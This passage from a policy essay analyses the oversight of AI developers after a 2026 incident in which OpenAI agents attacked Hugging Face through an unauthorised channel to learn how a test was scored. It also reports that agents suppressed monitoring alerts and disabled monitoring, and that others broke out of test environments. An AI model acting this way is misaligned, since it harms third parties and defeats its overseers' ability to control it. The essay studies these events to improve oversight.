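The investigators also lacked some kinds of access that an employee might have. They couldn't query the main model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*). They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

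METR also discloses a subtler limit, which is its dependence on good relationships with developers. Its staff knew that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents. This affected their judgement calls about drafting, editing and redaction, although METR stands by its substantive conclusions. OpenAI didn't have to threaten to withdraw access for this concern to influence the report. The disclosure is to METR's credit, but readers can't tell what a less dependent investigator would have written.

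### Agreement about the facts and disagreement about fault

OpenAI published its own 37-page report on 26 August, the same day as METR and Redwood's 91-page report. Forlini (2026) recounts in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that both reports describe agents that communicated through an unauthorised channel and link the misconduct to extremely hard or impossible tasks.

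This agreement would be stronger evidence if the investigations had been independent. OpenAI supplied METR's data, and METR's findings partly informed OpenAI's report. METR didn't see that report before publication and had no mandate to confirm its claims. Hugging Face's account, published on 29 July, was based on evidence from its own systems, so it was a better check on OpenAI's records of what happened there.

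The outside investigators still added to OpenAI's account. In July, OpenAI had said its model was looking for secret information it could use to cheat on a test. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, since they could already produce the answers. Protecting the answers better would not have removed that motive.

OpenAI's account of how it discovered the incident also became less flattering. Its July statement credited its security team with discovering the activity. According to Forlini, the August report says the internal alert that led OpenAI to its own agents came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach. OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, it could have responded faster to some early signals. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed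 several warnings that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of what its agents were doing, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He and the company therefore agree on some of the findings but disagree about fault. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", while OpenAI called it "unprecedented" and says every major AI laboratory has identified the same challenge.

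Bonta filed his suit in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. He accuses OpenAI of unfair practices, misleading the public and creating a public nuisance. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from those he considers risky, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). California still has to prove its allegations. OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out, that it has made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address misaligned models, and that it will continue to work with Bonta's office.

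Part of the case draws on OpenAI's own disclosures. Bonta cites the company's report that agents inside OpenAI had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Using such disclosures in court can make other overseers' work harder. Charnock and colleagues note that developers may worry that outside assessors will uncover improprieties that create legal risks.

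Suppose a developer would gain public trust worth $2 million by admitting assessors, but there is a 20 per cent chance that they would uncover something that adds $15 million to its losses in court. The expected cost is $3 million, so the developer keeps them out. A single overseer in charge of both the assessment and the lawsuit could promise to halve its claim over anything the developer reveals this way. That would cut the expected cost to $1.5 million, and the developer would let the assessors in. A separate attorney general has less reason to make this promise, because the assessors get much of the benefit.

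The reduced claim would also weaken the deterrent against the original misconduct, and an attorney general who ignored public admissions would be neglecting part of the job. But the example shows how one overseer's penalty can give a developer a reason not to cooperate with another overseer, even if both want the developer to be safer.

### The four assessors at OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised to do the same, as *Who Can Say No?* (2026) recounts. Later that month, executives of both companies and of Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to Huo, the companies pledged to monitor their systems' capabilities and whether the systems follow human intentions, and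 to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. These steps are voluntary, and the accord signalled that the government would not regulate for now.

The accord sets a shared but loose standard. A company could claim to have kept the pledge whether it gave one evaluator a few documents or gave several evaluators free access to its offices.

OpenAI named its first four embedded assessors in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will examine.

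| Assessor | Scope |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether selected models, including unreleased ones, could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it |
| METR | Alignment (whether models do what people intend) and monitoring, in two assessments focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, which trains a model by rewarding results |
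| Transluce | What is missing from OpenAI's own alignment evaluations of post-training, a late stage of a model's training |
| Goodfire | Models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers find faults and improve alignment |

Giving each assessor a separate area has an advantage when assessors are scarce. Suppose there are four assessors and four areas, faults are equally likely in each area, and an assessor misses 30 per cent of the faults in the area it examines. With one assessor in each area, they miss 30 per cent of all faults. With two in each of two areas, they miss only 9 per cent of the faults there if their errors are independent, but they miss every fault in the other two areas, or 54.5 per cent overall. Doubling up finds more faults only if more than about 77 per cent of them are in the two areas examined.

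But assessors with little overlap can't check each other. If Transluce overlooks a gap in the alignment evaluations, the other three may not be able to notice it. Separate scopes also give less protection against capture, since an assessor that stays silent about a fault needn't fear that another will report it. All four depend on OpenAI for access, and OpenAI redacts confidential information before they publish.

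Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded assessors cover at least alignment, the monitoring of a developer's internal agents, and the restrictions on those agents. OpenAI's assessors will examine alignment and monitoring, but none of their scopes, as described, is devoted to whether agents can bypass their restrictions, an issue close to the cause of the July incident. Apollo and METR may learn something about this indirectly.

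Most of the public criticism concerns access. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that the assessors have very narrow access and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

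Tomek Korbak, formerly OpenAI's technical contact for METR and Redwood's investigation, wrote that the company was quietly retreating from Altman's promise. He and two other safety employees voiced this concern after OpenAI dismissed them. His former role makes him well informed, but he may also have a grievance about his dismissal.

OpenAI answers that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It adds that assessors can ask to speak to employees outside the approved group and have a way to get statements from OpenAI about things they learn informally. The four assessors will also see models, training data and source code that outside evaluators rarely see, so the programme improves on most earlier testing even if it falls short of what Altman promised.

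The lack of settled standards explains only part of the shortfall. By September, the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, had outlined minimum conditions for credible embedded assessments, according to Charnock and colleagues. They propose giving evaluators the same access as employees who do similar work, and requiring developers to explain any refusal to share further information.

Agreement among evaluators could help here. A developer that chooses its evaluators can pass over one that insists on reading internal messages and pick one that doesn't. If every credible evaluator refused to work without a minimum level of access, the developer would have to provide it or go without a credible assessment. The evaluators would need to agree only on access, and could still use different methods and reach different conclusions.

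### How Anthropic's arrangement compares

Anthropic hosted an embedded assessment in March 2026, before the Hugging Face incident. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the company's systems for monitoring its internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. For METR and Redwood's work at OpenAI in July and August, three people spent six days reconstructing a past incident.

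The Anthropic pilot tested safeguards before they failed in public, which makes it a closer model for routine oversight. However, it covered only some of Anthropic's monitoring systems, and a single assessor could easily overlook faults that someone with a different background would find. The pilot lasted longer than the OpenAI inquiry, but neither gave the evaluators time to check whether the developer's fixes kept working.

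Amodei described Anthropic's commitment as unilateral and ongoing. If the company keeps it, assessors could follow changes in its systems and re-examine old faults. OpenAI's programme names organisations and defines their tasks, which makes it easier to see what is missing. A promise of permanent, employee-level access is broader, but its value depends on details such as whom evaluators can question and what they can publish. OpenAI's experience shows that a chief executive's promise can change a lot before an agreement is signed.

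### Why timing does not identify the cause

OpenAI announced most of its changes while several overseers were acting at once.

| Date in 2026 | What others did | What OpenAI did or announced |
|---|---|---|
| July | Hugging Face disclosed the breach on the 16th and published its report on the 29th | Accepted responsibility on the 21st and introduced strict controls on its infrastructure |
| 18 August | METR and Redwood had finished their last visit two days earlier | Announced several changes in safety practices and a rewrite of its Preparedness Framework |
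| 26 August | METR and Redwood published their report | Published its own report, with plans for isolation, monitoring, alignment and incident response |
| September | Amodei promised embedded evaluators, California issued a subpoena, and Trump presented the accord | Promised employee-like access for evaluators and signed the accord |
| November | California sued | Named four embedded assessors |

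With this many overseers, almost any change a developer makes will come soon after one of them acts. Suppose five overseers each take one public step every ten weeks, at random times. The chance that at least one of them acted in the two weeks before a given change is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent. A developer that ignored all five would therefore still appear to be responding to one of them in about two-thirds of its changes.

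California's lawsuit is unlikely to have prompted OpenAI's assessments. The state sued in the same week that OpenAI named its assessors, and the four agreements probably took much longer than that to negotiate. The state's investigation, public since September, could have contributed. ITPro writes that OpenAI admitted political pressure had forced it to act, but in the statement ITPro quotes, OpenAI said only that the assessments "also support" its commitments under the accord.

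Sometimes the influence comes even earlier. The banks in the previous section began adjusting their accounts in the two quarters before a federal examination. Similarly, a developer that fears a European fine might tighten its controls before the Commission has done more than ask questions. Someone reading a timeline of events would then credit whoever had acted more visibly.

The incident may also have caused both the inquiries and the changes. OpenAI had its own reasons to act, because its agents had broken into its research systems and embarrassed it in front of customers. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the changes announced on 18 August followed both the breach and OpenAI's determination that its forthcoming Astra model may have reached a critical threshold for cyber capabilities. That determination could have led to stricter rules even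 without the breach.

The content of a change can be better evidence of its cause than its date. METR's investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI. They asked how the company had put together its datasets, and it invited them back to clarify this. When they then reported that the data were incomplete, OpenAI invited them back again and gave them a more comprehensive set of transcripts. OpenAI took each step in response to a specific request, so METR very probably caused it. Similarly, Zhu found that Anthropic promises in its compliance framework to provide a list of changes, with justifications, within thirty days of any material update, in wording that follows California's law almost exactly. In both cases, the overseer's influence is clearest in what the developer disclosed, because changes in disclosure are easier to trace than changes in how a developer tests or contains its models.

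Comparing OpenAI with a company that had a similar incident but faced fewer inquiries would help to separate the causes. Anthropic isn't a clean comparison, because the Commission questioned it too and its first embedded assessment took place four months before the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI might therefore have eventually admitted embedded assessors without the inquiries, because Anthropic, its main rival, already had.

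## Designs for regulators and standards bodies with their own assessments

The events of 2026 don't show which overseer changed OpenAI's conduct, so a legislature designing oversight has to rely largely on theoretical models and evidence from other industries. It has four jobs to assign: setting the standard, testing a developer's model or safeguards, deciding whether they pass, and penalising a failure. Overseers may need to agree with each other in one job and work separately in another.

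| Design | Who sets the standard | Who tests | Who decides | Who penalises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single laboratory | The regulator | The regulator's own staff | The regulator | The regulator |
| Separate assessments | One standards body | Two or more assessors, who report before they confer | The regulator | The regulator |
| Overlapping regulators | Each regulator | Each regulator, if it can afford to | Each regulator | Each regulator |
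| Chosen verifiers | Each verifier, within limits set by the state | A verifier hired by the developer | That verifier | Nobody, though the verifier can withhold its approval |

### One regulator with its own laboratory

A single laboratory gives the developer one threshold to meet. Its staff can't leave the testing to another body, and the regulator can limit its demand to what its fines are large enough to enforce. The design is also quick and cheap because each test happens once. But no other body corrects the laboratory's mistakes. With the error rates used earlier, it would miss 30 per cent of breaches, and a developer that wanted to hide a breach the laboratory did detect would have only one body to win over.

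The European Union comes closest to this design. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model to investigate a risk to the whole Union, or to check compliance when the information it has collected isn't enough. The office must consult the AI Board first. It can ask for access to the model, including source code, and either run the tests itself or appoint independent experts. The Commission decides and imposes any fine.

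Some of those experts may come from the Scientific Panel, whose 60 members the Commission announced on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Members can't have a job or contract with an AI developer that could compromise their independence. The panel can put pressure on the AI Office, but its rules, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), don't make it a second testing body. For each task, the Commission may appoint a rapporteur to lead the work and two contributors. The three work as a team, so the AI Office gets one opinion rather than three separate assessments.

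The panel's strongest power is the qualified alert, a formal warning about a model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), an alert allows the Commission to demand documents, run evaluations and request measures from the developer. Issuing an alert takes a majority vote, or 31 of the 60 members. A rapporteur who wants the Commission to demand documents for a task needs the support of only a third, or 20. So 24 members who thought a model dangerous could back a request for documents but couldn't issue an alert.

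Only the rapporteur and contributors may see the documents that the Commission obtains this way. If an alert depended on those documents, the other 57 members would have to rely on their three colleagues' account when voting, so a large majority might reflect the judgement of only three people.

The panel also depends on the AI Office, which it advises. The Office helps run the panel's secretariat, can refuse its requests for documents and can close its alerts without acting. The rules provide for paying rapporteurs and contributors for work the Office requests, but not for alerts that members prepare on their own initiative. Each member therefore has a reason to free-ride by leaving unrequested alerts to others.

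### One standard and separate assessments

A regulator can keep a single threshold and still get a second opinion by commissioning two assessments against the same standard, comparing them and making the decision itself. The developer faces the same pressure and strictness as under a single laboratory, but the second assessment can catch errors in the first. Capture is also harder, because a developer that wants to hide a breach has to silence both assessors. The developer could still try to win over the regulator, but the regulator would then have to explain why it had ignored the assessors' findings.

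The drawback is the cost of a second assessment. Repeating METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack would take $400,000 of computing credits, or 4 per cent of CAISSI's annual budget of $10 million, before paying any staff. TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that the investigators read the agents' messages with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which had taken part in the attack, and couldn't rule out that it had misled them. A second team would add much more if it used another company's model to read the messages.

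The wording of the standard also affects how much a second assessment adds. If the standard prescribes one benchmark, every assessment shares that benchmark's faults. If it requires only "adequate" safeguards, each assessor can set its own threshold. A better standard would specify the result and leave the method open, for example by requiring a safeguard to stop 95 per cent of attempts by a skilled attacker.

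California considered something close to this in SB 813, a bill on private verifiers of AI models. A State Assembly analysis describes an earlier version with a state commission and audits against an "advanced safety standard". Several verifiers could therefore have tested against the same state standards. BSA, a software industry group, welcomed amendments in August 2026 that removed the commission and the state's duty to develop the standards.

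### Regulators that can each act alone

When several regulators can penalise the same conduct, a developer faces their combined pressure, and if it wins over one, it still has to deal with the others. Together, the regulators are also less likely to miss a breach, because any one of them can act on it. But they raise more false alarms, may set different thresholds and may each wait for another to do the expensive testing.

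American states are moving towards this design. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), California's SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Under SB 53, developers design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and government bodies can verify their claims. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and Illinois will require audits from 2028. A developer doing business in all three states and Europe would then answer to at least four authorities.

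SB 53's weak point is that it doesn't require outside verification. ARI, an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without it, the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. The expert report that preceded the law, which ARI cites, warned that "transparency alone is insufficient" because companies can distort public understanding of the evidence.

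The audits in Illinois could partly fill this gap for California and New York. If those states could obtain the results, they would learn about breaches they couldn't have found themselves. But if they relied on those audits instead of doing their own checks, a single poor audit could mislead all three states. California and New York would do better to draw their own conclusions from the auditor's data.

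Similar laws make regulators less likely to disagree over strictness and spare developers some duplicated work. They can also share the same omission. For example, neither California nor the EU requires developers to identify each commitment they have changed. Separate assessments add little delay when regulators work in parallel, as the American and European aviation authorities did on the 737 MAX, but they can add months when regulators wait for one another.

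### Verifiers chosen by the developer

California's governor signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, describes it as a voluntary framework that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until the start of 2028 to set the criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods. No developer has to hire a verifier, but an audit to a recognised standard counts as relevant but not conclusive evidence if someone later sues over harm.

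Different methods can reduce correlated errors, but here they also help developers find an easy test. The state pays little for the testing and developers get quick answers, but developers face only weak pressure, and thresholds may fall as verifiers compete for clients.

SB 813 allows verifiers to charge market rates but forbids fees that depend on the result. A developer therefore can't pay only for a pass, but a verifier may still pass a model to keep its client. Suppose a client brings in $100,000 of profit a year, and the verifier expects to keep the client for five years if it passes the model and lose the client if it doesn't. An honest failing report would cost the verifier $500,000 in profit. If a false pass carried a 5 per cent chance of losing a designation worth $5 million, its expected cost would be only $250,000, so the verifier would be better off passing the model. The state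 could raise that chance by repeating some of the tests, as the researchers in Gujarat did, but SB 813 doesn't require this.

A companion law regulates the auditors more closely. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), California must set up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may conduct the audits the law covers. Auditors may not seek or accept a job with a company while auditing it, and they must turn down audits if other ties would impair their independence. Anyone can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the registry or refer it to the attorney general.

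The agency estimated that an earlier version of the registry would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). That is between half and all of CAISSI's budget, and it would pay for supervising auditors rather than testing models. Registration should remove the worst auditors, but developers will still choose among the rest.

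Insurers could also act as private verifiers by inspecting developers and charging more to those with weak safeguards. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) notes critics' examples of insurers that underpriced risk to win market share or encouraged box-ticking. Trout favours a single specialised insurer for catastrophic AI risks, ideally a mutual, owned by its customers. Members of a mutual pay for one another's disasters, so each has a reason to want the others inspected. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which didn't fund the research.

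An industry standards body could also stop developers from shopping around, if they all had to use it. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body to test advanced models before release. In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed one modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the US securities industry's self-regulator. A federal agency supervises FINRA, which can fine or expel brokerage firms.

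In mid-September 2026, the AI version was still under discussion. With compulsory membership and similar powers, it would be a single laboratory run by the industry. It could attract better engineers than a government agency and would know the technology well. But the companies it tested would also pay for it, so a public regulator would need to see its data and be able to overrule it. If the body had no powers of its own, developers could ignore it as they can other evaluators. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", including a duty to fix what they find.

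Elon Musk proposed that developers test one another's models instead. A rival would search hard for faults but would also gain from exaggerating them. Companies that tested each other every few months might eventually prefer to be lenient, as Laffont feared would happen with regulators who supervise one another.

### Sharing a standard without sharing errors

Blind first reports, in which each assessor files its method, raw results and conclusion with the regulator before seeing anyone else's, can let assessors apply the same standard without copying each other's mistakes. The AI Office could probably do this under its existing powers by appointing two experts to evaluate the same model separately. It should also compare their methods beforehand, because both reports will be wrong if they rely on the same faulty benchmark.

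Random assignment prevents developers from choosing a lenient assessor. Suppose one assessor misses 50 per cent of breaches and another misses 10 per cent. A developer hiding a breach would pick the first and have a 50 per cent chance of escaping detection. Choosing between the two at random cuts this to 30 per cent, and assessors no longer lose future work by failing a client. California's registry could supply the names. Random assignment would help less if only a few assessors were competent and all of them also worked for the developers as consultants.

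Rotation limits the damage from one assessor's blind spots, because a new assessor is less likely to miss the same breach. But each new assessor has to learn the developer's systems. Rotation can also be predictable. American banks knew which supervisor was coming next and adjusted their accounts in advance, so it would be better to draw the next assessor at random shortly before each assessment.

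Published dissent shows the regulator how much the experts agreed. In the EU's Scientific Panel, votes of 60 to 0 and 31 to 29 both produce an alert, while 29 votes in favour produce none. The secretariat must publish the panel's opinions, apart from confidential material, but the regulation has no rule on dissent. The panel could add one to its rules of procedure. If it published the votes and the minority's reasons, the AI Office would know that 29 experts saw a danger even when there was no alert. A developer could also cite the dissent to argue, sometimes with good reason, that the standard was unclear.

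Finally, assessors need a deadline and a named body to settle disputes, or a developer could benefit from their deadlock. The rules must also specify what happens if time runs out. If the developer can then release its model, it gains by supplying data late, but if it can't, an assessor that opposes the release gains by prolonging the argument. One solution is to extend the deadline for delays by the developer but not for delays by the assessors.

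The EU has named a decision-maker, the AI Office, and given it a short deadline of two weeks to process an alert. But the two weeks run from when the AI Office receives a complete alert, and an alert stops counting as complete whenever the office asks for more information. Limiting the number of these requests would make the deadline firmer.

### From two test results to one decision

Suppose a standard requires a safeguard to block at least 95 per cent of attempts to get dangerous help from a model. One assessor tries a fixed list of 200 prompts, and the safeguard blocks 194 of them, or 97 per cent. Another lets skilled testers rephrase their requests after each refusal, and the safeguard blocks 176 of 200 attempts, or 88 per cent. If the safeguard were equally likely to block both kinds of attempt, a gap this large would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand.

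The assessors should first repeat some of each other's tests. If neither can reproduce the other's result, they disagree about the findings and need more testing. If both can, they agree that the safeguard blocks 97 per cent of fixed prompts and 88 per cent of rephrased ones. They then disagree about the standard, in particular whether "attempts" includes rephrased prompts, which more testing can't settle.

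A standards body that handles such a dispute would help the regulator more by reporting both results than by giving one agreed figure. The average, 92.5 per cent, would be a poor choice because it describes neither kind of attack. A useful report would also include the methods and margins of error, the point on which the assessors differ, and any test that could settle the disagreement. The standards body can recommend how to read its own standard, but the regulator should decide the consequences for the developer.

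Under California's new laws, an attorney general might never hear that two auditors had disagreed. SB 813 requires verifiers to report each year on their methods, governance and funding, but not on the models that failed. Under AB 1405, the auditor gives its report to the company it audited.

Now suppose each assessment takes six weeks, repeating the other assessor's tests takes two, and a regulator's decision takes one. Both assessors are available under every design.

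| Design | Assessments | Time to a decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single laboratory | 1 | 7 weeks | Pass or fail, depending on the method the laboratory uses |
| Separate assessments | 2 | 9 weeks | One decision, based on both results |
| Overlapping regulators | 2 | 7 weeks if they work in parallel, 13 or more if one waits for the other's results | Pass from one regulator, fail from the other |
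| Chosen verifiers | 1 or 2 | 6 weeks, or 12 if the developer tries the stricter verifier first | Pass |

A single laboratory that used only fixed prompts would approve the safeguard after seven weeks, and perhaps nobody would learn that it is weak against rephrased prompts. If the laboratory had two teams, its director could settle their dispute quickly, but outsiders would still see only the final answer.

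With separate assessments, the regulator learns during the two extra weeks what the dispute is about. It might rule that rephrased attempts count, because real attackers don't give up after one refusal. It could then order the developer to improve the safeguard by a set date but not fine the developer, since the wording had been unclear. The standards body could clarify the standard for everyone. Both assessors' reports would be public, so the developer could challenge the ruling and other regulators could learn from it.

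When overlapping regulators set different standards, the developer can choose whether to meet the stricter one everywhere or only where it is required. Suppose the stronger safeguard costs $1 million a year in each of two markets, and maintaining two versions costs another $500,000. Upgrading only in the strict regulator's market costs $1.5 million, compared with $2 million for upgrading in both, so users in the lenient market keep the weaker safeguard. If maintaining two versions cost $2 million, the developer would upgrade everywhere, and the strict regulator would in effect set the standard for both markets. This assumes that the strict regulator can impose a large enough penalty and that the developer doesn't leave its market.

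A developer that chooses its verifier can hire the one that uses fixed prompts and get approval in six weeks. If it starts with the stricter verifier and fails, it can withhold the result and try the other. A public record of every assessment begun, not only those that end in approval, would expose the failed attempt.

### Joining or separating regulators

When experts are scarce, a single regulator can put them all on the most dangerous model. It can also give the developer one answer and act without negotiating with anyone. But to act quickly, it must also be willing to act. Washington Mutual's main supervisor had the power to act alone and waited for years. Having several regulators offers some protection against such inaction, and against a political superior who wants to bury a finding.

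Lobbying is another argument for separation. Fiocco and Scarpa, in *The regulation of interdependent markets*, ask whether one regulator or two should oversee a pair of monopolists that sell substitutes, such as gas and electricity. If regulators know the firms' costs, one is better. More gas makes electricity less valuable, but two regulators who each consider only one market ignore this and order too much of both.

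The answer can change when only the firms know their costs, because they can then profit from that knowledge. Each firm lobbies its regulator to give more weight to its profits. If one regulator oversees both firms, a firm that lobbies successfully produces more and the other produces less. Neither firm considers the other's loss, so both lobby harder than they would if they acted together.

Let *z* measure how easily one product replaces the other, from 0 for unrelated products to almost 1 for near-perfect substitutes. If *h* is a firm's gain from a little more favour when the regulators are separate, its gain under a single regulator is

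*h* / (1 − *z*²)

The gain under a single regulator is a third higher at *z* = 0.5 and 2.8 times as high at *z* = 0.8. Fiocco and Scarpa show that separate regulators are better once the products are close enough substitutes, provided the cost of lobbying doesn't rise too steeply. When the products are weak substitutes, the benefit of coordination is greater and one regulator is better.

An earlier version, *The Regulation of Interdependent Markets*, assumes that firms lobby a single regulator jointly. Let *η* be the extra cost of lobbying for two firms instead of one, from 0 (no extra cost) to 1 (double the cost). The single regulator favours the firms more than separate regulators would only if

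(1 + *z*)(1 + *η*) < 2

At *z* = 0.5, joint lobbying must therefore cost less than 1.33 times as much as lobbying by one firm. Here, when the firms' products are closer substitutes, a single regulator is less biased, because it cuts output and leaves the firms less profit to lobby for. The case for separation depends on whether firms lobby as rivals or as allies. AI developers do both. They compete for the same customers, but three of the largest have discussed creating a standards body together.

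The model applies only loosely to AI oversight. Each of its separate regulators oversees one firm, so it addresses how to divide companies among regulators, not whether two regulators should check the same company. Its regulators also set output and pay subsidies, which AI regulators don't do. But a single office that approved every frontier AI model could well face the same kind of lobbying, since each developer would gain from a quick approval for itself and a slow one for its rivals. Giving each developer its own regulator would reduce that lobbying but make thresholds inconsistent.

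Regulators can also share experts without merging. National authorities that enforce the AI Act can ask the Scientific Panel for help, although the AI Office decides whether each request is necessary. If the EU's 27 member states divided the panel's 60 experts equally, each would have about two, too few to cover the skills needed to test a frontier model. A common pool gives every authority access to specialists and leaves it free to make its own decisions. The authorities should still vary which experts they use, because if several authorities relied on the same few people, one mistake could mislead them all.
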